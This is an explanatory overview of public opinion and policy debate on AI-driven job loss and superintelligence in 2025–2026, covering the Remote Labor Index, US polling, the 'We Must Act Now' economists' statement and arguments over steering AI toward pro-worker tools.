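# Public and policy responses to AI job loss and the prospect of superintelligence

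## AI job loss and superintelligence as two policy questions

Governments face two uncertain prospects as artificial intelligence (AI) improves. Employers may hand work to machines faster than the people who now do it can find other work. Companies may also build AI systems that outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and it is unclear whether people could still control them. Economists, AI researchers and politicians disagree about how likely and how near each prospect is. They also disagree about whether to put laws and programmes in place before any harm appears or to wait and respond to what happens.

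### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps, opening files, running software and checking its output. The most useful single measure of what agents can do is the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects. When the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, had completed 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report on the latest ranking. The runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3%.

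Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test described in *Remote Labor Index* mostly by buying finished work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Its 240 projects range from 3D modelling and architecture to audio, video and data analysis (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished product. An agent receives the brief and the files. Trained evaluators then compare its product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

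The 41.3% figure applies only to the projects tested, not to remote work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily inspect it on their platform. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and a $10,000 project counts the same as a $200 one. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents do best at sound effects, logos, written reports and gathering data, and worst at projects where many files must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house. Models did less well in a different test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none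 met the standard the group sets for its employees.

How fast the score has risen matters as much as its level. In April 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil, 2026), presented the index as evidence for people who think AI falls well short of real work, because the best agent in March had completed 4.17% of the projects. By July the record was 15.8%. From launch to November the score doubled about four times, or roughly once every three months. That pace cannot last long, since only one more doubling fits below 100%, and the remaining projects may well be the hardest.

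### Displacement and exposure

An AI system that passes a test may still not displace any workers. Displacement means the loss of a worker's job, or of a job that an employer would otherwise have offered, because a machine does the work. Tawil gives the example of a shop where four checkout kiosks replace four cashiers and one employee oversees them. Displacement can also happen without a layoff. If a law firm that used to hire ten graduates a year hires four because software does the rest of the junior work, it has displaced six people, who will probably never know it.

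Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure whether the jobs will disappear. In an early study, researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated that over 46% of workers could do most of their tasks faster with GPT-4, once developers had built suitable software around it. Tawil treats figures like this as an upper bound on automation. In tests, too, AI does much better on separate tasks than on whole projects. On a set of common workplace tasks compiled by OpenAI, expert judges rated the output of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. That same month, the best agent completed 4.17% of whole freelance projects.

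Radiologists are the standard example of an occupation that grew despite its exposure to AI. Much of their work is reading scans, and software became good at recognising images early. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted in 2016 that machines would soon make human radiologists unnecessary. Hospitals then hired more radiologists and paid them better, as the economics writer Noah Smith recounts on his blog, Noahpinion.

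Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists who spend half their time reading scans and the other half on other work, such as taking biopsies and talking with surgeons. Software that halves the reading time frees a quarter of their hours. With the same number of patients, the hospital now needs only seven or eight radiologists. If quicker and cheaper scans bring in a third more patients, it still needs all ten. The radiologists are equally exposed to the software in both cases, but the number of jobs depends on how much demand rises when scans cost less. Higher demand would be less likely to protect those jobs if software could also do the other half of the work.

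### What superintelligence means, and what the US government now means by it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. The agent that led the Remote Labor Index in March 2026 would have ranked far below the top in November. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence means an AI system that exceeds human ability across most cognitive domains. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent if it were merely competent, cheap and available to every office in the world.

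No existing system fits the definition of superintelligence, because present models are too uneven. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos, solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Yet Fable still fails at more than half of the freelance projects. Definitions also vary, so anyone who drafts a law on superintelligence has to choose one. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives a stricter definition, which requires machines to surpass people in every domain.

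US official documents now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order covers websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, but agencies need not revise old ones. It defines the new term as existing law defines AI, to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so a spam filter would count. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose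 a definition for Congress to put into law.

A federal document about "super intelligence" may just concern a chatbot. The White House has used the phrase for America.gov, a portal where people ask questions about government services. The phrase also appears in the name of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Business Standard describes as a voluntary set of safety checks for companies that develop advanced AI models. Those models need not be superintelligent. Here, "superintelligence" as one word keeps its older meaning of a system that exceeds people across most cognitive domains.

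### How the two prospects are linked, and how they differ

Job loss and loss of control could have the same cause. A system able to do nearly all cognitive work could do the jobs of accountants, but also those of hackers, propagandists, military planners and AI researchers, and it would be hard to restrain if it worked against the people in charge of it. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continue, AIs "capable of all remote work or of overthrowing governments" might arrive within a year, though he added that they might not. Some organisations also address both concerns. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter announced the Remote Labor Index in the same issue that reported an open letter, with 50,000 signatures, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

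AI job loss and superintelligence could each arrive without the other. Reliable software for routine office work might displace millions of people without being able to outwit anyone. A laboratory might build a superintelligence and lose control of it before ordinary firms had begun to use it, while employment was still normal.

The harms would fall on different people. When a firm automates, some workers lose and its customers or shareholders usually gain, so a government could choose to tax those gains to compensate the workers. If people lost control of a superintelligence, the harm could reach everyone, including its builders and people in countries that had no say in building it.

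Job loss and superintelligence also differ in pace. Employers adopt software firm by firm and statisticians count jobs every month, so officials would have some chance of seeing displacement as it happened. People disagree about how much warning that would give. Tawil describes one camp that expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade and another that expects the change to take several decades or longer. The worry about superintelligence is that AI systems which do AI research would speed up their own improvement, and that progress would compound faster than people could assess it, so there might be no small early disaster to learn from.

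A government that acts late on job loss can still pay benefits, fund training or subsidise wages. Late help does not fully compensate everyone, and a worker who loses a trade at 55 may never earn as much again, but the government can still act and correct its mistakes. People who lost control of a superintelligence would lose that power, which is the main reason someone might demand more caution about superintelligence than about jobs. This argument applies only if loss of control is a real possibility, and many sceptics deny that it is, or think it too remote to justify restrictions now.

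### Acting early and waiting

An anticipatory policy is a measure that a government adopts before anyone has observed the harm it addresses, based on a forecast or a risk. Examples include a bill to ban superintelligence and a retraining fund for workers whose employers have not yet laid anyone off. Under a wait-and-see policy, a government adopts new measures only after harm appears. Meanwhile, it can collect better data and keep paying existing unemployment insurance. Legislators can combine the two approaches with a trigger, a condition such as a given unemployment rate that automatically starts a programme. They set the condition in advance but spend the money only if the harm occurs.

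People can favor different approaches to job loss and superintelligence. Noah Smith refused to sign "We Must Act Now", a statement by economists on transformative AI, and explained why on Noahpinion. He wrote that inaction might be the right move on the economic side, partly because he saw no wave of job losses in the US employment figures. But he called AI a very severe security threat and agreed that "we must act on that". Security is a broader subject than superintelligence because it includes people misusing ordinary AI, but Smith still treats catastrophic risks differently from job loss.

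The economist Daron Acemoglu, who did sign, wants governments to steer AI now towards tools that complement workers. He has also written, as Tawil notes, that neither theory nor data supports forecasts of extraordinary productivity gains in the near future. So a person can favour early action on jobs without expecting AI to become anything like a superintelligence.

### Earlier alarms

Fear that machines will take people's work is much older than AI. In 1811 stocking-knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash the knitting frames of employers who had cut their pay, and the movement spread to cloth-finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. They called themselves Luddites, after a probably mythical leader named Ned Ludd. Many had worked with machines all their lives, and their quarrel was with employers who used machinery to undercut skilled wages. Parliament responded in 1812 by making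 frame-breaking punishable by death. Hand-weavers were right to be afraid. Tawil writes that wages and employment in their trade fell sharply after the mechanized loom spread, and many thousands of artisans lost their work. Total employment in Britain nevertheless grew over the century, so the episode supports fears for particular workers more than fears for work in general.

In the early 1960s, many people in the United States were alarmed by automation in factories and offices. Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment was about 5%. Its members came from business, trade unions, universities and civil rights organisations, and they published their report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in early 1966. The commission concluded that automation did displace particular workers, but that overall unemployment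 depended mainly on total demand for goods and services, which the government could raise through tax and spending policy. It still recommended public jobs for people who could find no other work, a guaranteed minimum income, two years of free education after high school, a computerised national job-matching service, and help for families who moved to find work. By the time the report came out, unemployment had dropped below 4%, and Congress never enacted the guaranteed income.

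## What the public fears and wants

Most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, and a sizeable minority fear it could end humanity. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say the federal government does too little to regulate it. How strictly Americans want to restrain AI depends a good deal on how pollsters word the question.

### The autumn 2026 polls

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half gave innovation the same importance, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*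 (2026), and slightly fewer gave it to competition with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between goals that conflict.

Two weeks later, from 9 to 13 October, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* about particular dangers of AI. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's account carried in The Pulse of NH, reports that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Hacking of secure computer systems worried more people, at 73%. Only 13% saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs. While 57% called AI bad for society, half said it was good for them personally.

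Polls that ask about jobs in different ways find that similar shares of Americans expect AI to reduce them. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of jobs in the United States, and 65% chose a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier.

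Answers about extinction are much less stable. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, and 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September the London firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults, in a poll for the news organisation Politico, to rate the risk on a scale. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A newspaper could report from those answers that one American in six fears extinction, or that nearly two in three do. "High risk" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that high because extinction would be so bad, or low because it probably won't happen.

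### Party and age

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on nearly every question, but the size of the gap varies. In the October poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk to jobs, while 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. For rising economic inequality, the shares were 66% and 36%. Republicans were also divided over Trump's handling of AI, with approval at 80% among those who identify with his MAGA movement and 49% among other Republicans.

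Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that it was. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76% and 54%. By then Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him, though the polls used different panels, which could account for part of the change. Republican support for regulation has been steadier. The share of Republicans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% in February and March to 58% in June and July. In October, 54% of Republicans told Ipsos that the government was not doing enough.

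Differences by age are less consistent. In October, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs. But in May, younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). YouGov also found that 28% of people under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older people.

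Part of the conflict may come from how pollsters group ages. In the Annenberg survey, 74% of people under 30 wanted more regulation, the highest share of any age group, while people aged 30 to 49 had the lowest, at 64%. A poll that groups everyone under 45 together mixes the two. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, though, so the 74% could easily be off by six points. Young people's views are also changing quickly. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans cooled towards AI this year after two years of warming to it, young adults most of all.

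### Slowing, pausing and banning

In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded from a poll of 2,051 adults that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Four other polls make that conclusion less certain. In December 2025, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm interviewed 1,001 registered voters for Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The other three polls date from September 2026, when current and former Anthropic staff were warning publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. Public First's poll for Politico included a question on pausing AI development. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence,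 according to Common Dreams.

| Poll | Choice offered, in brief | For restraint | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | Slowing AI development would be a good thing, or a bad thing | 55% | 13% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 (Blaze Media) | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue it for the benefits | 48% | 31% |
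| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Support or oppose a bill that temporarily pauses advanced AI and permanently bans superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

The ban has 20 points more support than the pause even though it is the strictest measure, which suggests that people weren't judging the measures on strictness alone. Part of the gap arises because about a third of people in the Reuters poll took no side, compared with only 7% in the Data for Progress poll. Among people who took a side, 81% favoured slowing, 61% pausing and 73% the bill.

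The rest of the difference probably comes from whether each question mentioned the downsides of restraint. Public First reminded people that continuing could bring large benefits, and support for restraint fell. Data for Progress described a bill and asked for a yes or no, and many people will agree to a safety measure when nobody mentions its downsides. This also applies to the 86% of 1,007 likely voters who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

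Public support for a pause predates the warnings of September 2026. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults about "expert-level" and "superhuman" systems. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved such systems safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. A pause until safety is proven is easy to support, since few people would argue for building something unsafe. Together, these polls suggest that a clear majority wants AI to develop more slowly and under more rules. Support for stopping could be anywhere from just under half to about two-thirds, and no poll here tested whether it lasts after people hear the case against a ban.

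### Whether the United States is typical

Public First's September poll covered more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with 48% in the United States, according to the Romanian news story *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026). In every country, more people chose a pause than chose to continue.

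Americans' answers were more extreme and more partisan than those in the other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the survey, reports that 17% of people in the United States said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, against an average of 12% across the six countries. In Europe and Canada, opinion on the pace of AI mostly cut across party lines. Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 split almost evenly, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing, and nearly half said the United States should keep its lead over other countries in AI even if that meant taking risks. All six countries are rich Western democracies, so the survey does not show whether people in China or India feel the same way.

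### What people want done about job loss

People worried about jobs could want cash, retraining, public jobs, or limits on AI itself. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* finds that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income because they value work. A plurality in the same survey thought every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a Justice Research Group poll of about 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive organisation. In that poll, 73% worried that AI would lead to job losses and 62% that it would affect them or people close to them.

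These polls can't show that fear of AI makes people want more government help. Someone who already favours higher taxes and benefits may also be quicker to believe that employers will replace workers with AI. To separate cause from correlation, researchers give some randomly chosen participants a piece of information or an experience and compare their answers with those of the other participants.

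The results of such experiments conflict. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that those who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI also wanted higher taxes and more generous government handouts. Telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs changed the levels of tax and handouts they preferred. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, showed Americans a story about automation, and their support for government intervention did not rise. They thought firms were justified in automating and did not consider it especially unfair to workers.

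People may find a number about their own occupation more persuasive than a story about someone else's. Their prior beliefs matter too. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about automation's likely effect on employment. The findings made people less worried, but whether they raised or lowered demand for policy depended on what people had expected. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that people directly exposed to generative AI felt no more at risk than others and liked the technology more, yet were more supportive of progressive social policy.

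The evidence is therefore mixed on whether alarm about AI builds support for a bigger safety net. These four experiments also came before AI agents could finish a large share of freelance projects. More recently, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, tracking both their survey answers and whether they signed online petitions. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, but limited knowledge of the subject. They also note that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

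### Data centres, unions and protests

Much of the public's resistance to AI has focused on data centres, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI models. In October 66% of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Opposition was strongest in rural areas, at 78%, and among people under 30, at 80%. In the Quinnipiac poll people's main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise.

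Opposing a data centre need not mean fearing superintelligence, or even job loss. But residents can object to a data centre at a planning meeting, which they can't do for a training run. Garekar (2026) reports in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that people in the suburbs of Philadelphia have put up signs against data centres. The environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich, who wants more openness from the industry rather than an end to building, has collected nearly 4,000 complaints from around the country. About 6 in 10 Americans would limit how many new data centres companies can build, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

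Unions have mostly asked for a say in how employers use AI. According to Garekar, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, demands guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts, and a ban on automating decisions to hire, fire or discipline people. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, wants a veto over any technology that affects patient care. The Communications Workers of America has already negotiated safeguards that include openness about automated surveillance at work. Journalists in its NewsGuild branch won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two error-prone AI tools in May 2026. Contracts like these protect only union members, and most of the office workers whose jobs AI could affect do not belong to a union.

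Protests against AI itself have drawn smaller crowds, at least in New York, where Fortune published a photo of a small group holding signs outside City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, AI and data centres became prominent issues in close races for governor and senator in Ohio and for senator in Michigan. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House, particularly from its support for data centres. Birnbaum writes that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation.

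Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. In the October poll, 26% trusted Democrats more, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. A candidate could therefore gain votes by opposing a local data centre without having a position on superintelligence, and the election result would be weak evidence of what voters wanted done about superintelligence or jobs.

### Priority and price

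Polls are a good guide to which AI policies people favor, but they are much worse at showing how much people care. A member of Congress who votes for stricter rules on AI can expect most constituents of either party to approve. Yet in the *Argument* poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. A politician who ignored AI in June therefore risked few votes. The interviews took place before the warnings of September, so the 6% may be out of date.

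The 48% who chose a pause and the 68% who backed a ban were also not told what they might have to give up for it. The closest evidence is about building AI faster. Only 12% would support a data centre that raised monthly energy prices by $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Slowing AI down might mean a delayed medicine, a smaller pension or a lead lost to China, which most people would find harder to picture than a higher electricity bill. A pollster could tell some people, chosen at random, that a one-year pause would cost their household $10 a month and tell others $100, then compare how many still supported it.

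## The case for preparing before jobs are lost

Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, but pollsters have seldom asked them to choose a plan. "We Must Act Now", the best-known expert case for starting now, urges preparation but names no policy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers published the 88-word statement on 13 July 2026. The people behind it want different things from governments, ranging from better statistics to a change in what AI companies build.

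### The statement and its signatories

The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. They argued that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

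Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers' announcement, reports that 16 Nobel laureates had signed at the release, while Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) counted 15. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* lists Paul Krugman from the political left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, and former policymakers such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

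The list shows that concern about AI and work crosses party lines. The signatories may not expect a transformation, though, because the claims about AI's progress and effects use only "may" and "could". Someone who gave radical progress a one-in-ten chance could honestly sign. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes a survey in which most economists expected AI to speed up growth only a little. They thought rapid progress was unlikely but plausible, and expected it to eliminate millions of jobs if it came. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reports that in June *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on the number of jobs. Eight expected no change, five a loss and three a gain. An economist with any of these views could still want a plan in case many jobs are lost.

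### Why the organisers would not wait for proof

The statement contains almost no argument. The organisers gave the reasoning in comments they released with it, and each stressed a different step.

Korinek worries that AI may allow societies only a few years to adapt. "Steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt," he said. Recent technical progress supports him, as the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. But displacement depends on how fast employers reorganise their work, which may happen much more slowly. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in a note to his repost of Noah Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), wrote that major waves of technology since 1870 have usually taken about 30 years to work through the economy. He was not convinced that AI would take only ten, but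 allowed that it might. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who signed the statement, also doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters claim.

Past transitions took decades partly because displaced workers had to wait for new kinds of work to appear. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe how weavers' earnings in Britain fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. Wages eventually recovered as railways, more technical factories and offices created jobs that needed new skills. New kinds of work also emerged in the United States, where more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But these jobs did not always help displaced workers. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial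 jobs that often required a degree.

If AI caused the job losses within a few years and new occupations still took decades to develop, far more people would lose their jobs before new ones existed. Korinek's comparison is worrying only under those conditions. New occupations might also appear faster than before, but the historical record is not enough to tell whether they would.

Agrawal argued that AI could raise living standards broadly or concentrate wealth severely, depending on how people redesign their political and economic institutions today. He said they could not wait for the full transformation while relying on arrangements designed for an earlier world. He gave no figures for how long such a redesign takes, but Acemoglu and colleagues describe a relevant case. In 2009, when about 10% of hospitals had electronic health records, Congress began using payments and penalties to get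 hospitals to adopt them. Nearly all had them within a decade. That was fast for a change of that size, but it would still be too slow if Korinek is right about AI.

Governments can send out money much more quickly than they can build good training courses or a civil service that understands AI. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Congress took only weeks to add $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Agrawal's argument for preparing early is therefore stronger for things that take years to build than for cash payments.

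Cunningham is concerned about how little we know. "We are driving in the fog," he said, calling for a coordinated effort to bring clarity. That is a reason to do research and to favour measures that would be useful however AI turns out. It does little to justify a measure that helps in only one future, because a government that can't see ahead could easily choose the wrong measure.

Korinek concluded that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". But most of his opponents would act on evidence well short of certainty, and some, like John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, think policymakers do not yet know enough to act sensibly. The two sides disagree about how much warning the evidence would give, and whether a government could do enough in the time left.

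### Measuring, protecting and steering

"Act" could mean collecting better data, protecting people who lose their jobs, or changing the kind of AI that companies build. A person can support any one of these and reject the others.

Brynjolfsson told *The New York Times* that better data is one of his highest priorities. With the payroll company ADP, he runs a dashboard that follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *We are driving in the fog* that this much detail is needed because job losses among young people in a few occupations can disappear in a national average. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI, some based on records of what people do with chatbots and others on judgements of what AI could do in theory. The measures differed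 most for the jobs usually considered most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

Collecting data costs little, and people who would rather wait need the data just as much, because waiting works only if officials notice the harm. DeLong still found the phrase "act now to understand" contradictory, and would instead think first, reach a rough consensus and then act.

The statement does not specify any protections, but others have suggested some. Platformer mentions an overhaul of unemployment insurance, money to help displaced workers move, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the gap when someone has to take a lower-paid job. These protections do not require forecasting which occupations AI will affect. A laid-off bookkeeper needs an income whether software or a recession caused the layoff. Legislators could also write any of these protections to take effect when unemployment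 reaches a set level.

Steering is the most ambitious of the three because it would use incentives or rules to push companies towards tools that complement workers. Statistics and benefits leave companies free to build whatever sells. Steering has also divided economists more than anything else in the statement.

### Acemoglu's case for steering

Acemoglu wrote on X that the organisers approached him and that he could not have signed their initial version. He said he helped revise it and wholeheartedly agreed with the new ending, which calls for steering AI, but he did not say which words were his. Smith guesses that the organisers added the steering passage to win his signature, since steering is the main idea of *Power and Progress*, the book Acemoglu wrote with Simon Johnson. But at least two of the organisers hold a similar view. Brynjolfsson wants to guide AI "to complement humans rather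 than simply imitate them", and Korinek, in an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes research with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz on directing technology to increase the demand for labour.

Acemoglu, Johnson and their MIT colleague David Autor set out the fullest version of the argument in February 2026. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. To show how hard this definition is to meet, they imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who need federal certification to work unsupervised and earned a median of $79,000 in 2024.

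- An "automator" guides an untrained person through each inspection and repair by camera and headset. Airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training, so mechanics' wages fall.
- An "assistant" reads diagnostic data, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork. The mechanic still needs training and can now deal with rarer faults, but junior mechanics can also compete for work that only senior ones used to do.
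- A training tool teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that job yet, so the newcomers take nothing from existing workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues count only the spacecraft tool as unambiguously pro-worker, and they concede that such cases are rare. The assistant comes close, though some workers would lose out. They argue that companies pursue too much automation and too little of the other kinds of technology. They don't object to automation in general, because it lowers prices and can raise wages for those who remain employed.

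A business would normally adopt whatever made its workers most productive, so advocates of early preparation have to explain why the market fails here. One reason is that firms can profit from automation even when it wastes resources. Suppose a technician earns $80,000 at one firm but could earn only $60,000 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $70,000. The firm saves $10,000 by buying the machine. But the economy spends $70,000 to free a person whose work elsewhere is worth about $60,000, and ends up $10,000 worse off. The firm gains only because the technician loses $20,000 in pay.

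Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the developers. The leading AI companies already know how to sell automation software to large businesses, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. They add that many AI researchers see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people at most work, as their field's highest goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to work on a better assistant for mechanics in the meantime.

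How far the market falls short is uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotal evidence and an "informal assessment". They also acknowledge that firms may avoid pro-worker tools simply because the tools don't work well enough or are less profitable.

### Whether anyone could steer

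Smith thinks it is close to impossible to steer technology toward complementing workers, because nobody knows when they invent something whether it will complement workers or replace them. In 1765, James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton knew as much about AI as anyone, yet he wrongly predicted that it would replace radiologists. The effect on workers is harder to predict the more uses a technology has, and AI has many.

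The MIT economists' examples partly support him. They describe an AI assistant for cleaners, which gives advice on each job and checks the result by camera, as potentially pro-worker. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers through an app that the economists guess uses much the same technology, and they would not call that pro-worker. The difference is what the employer wants from the tool. The economists can't say which use will become more common, or whether employers will decide that the cleaners' assistant is more profitable as a surveillance tool.

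Pro-worker AI is hard even to define. Ride-hailing apps lowered the relative pay of taxi drivers, because newcomers no longer needed to know the streets, but they also gave work to many people who had never driven a taxi. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count the apps as pro-worker, though many of the new drivers might. After reading their paper, the economist Joshua Gans complained that he still did not know what pro-worker AI was.

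Smith also asks who would do the steering. He imagines a panel of experts who use gut instinct to hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random, hindering inventors without protecting anyone's job. He doubts that Acemoglu would do better than the technologists, and says that many later studies contradicted Acemoglu's finding that firms that buy robots hire fewer people. According to Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*, Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who signed the statement, wants "collective, democratic choices" rather than market forces to decide. Democratic choice would give people the right to steer, but it would not help them predict how a tool will affect jobs.

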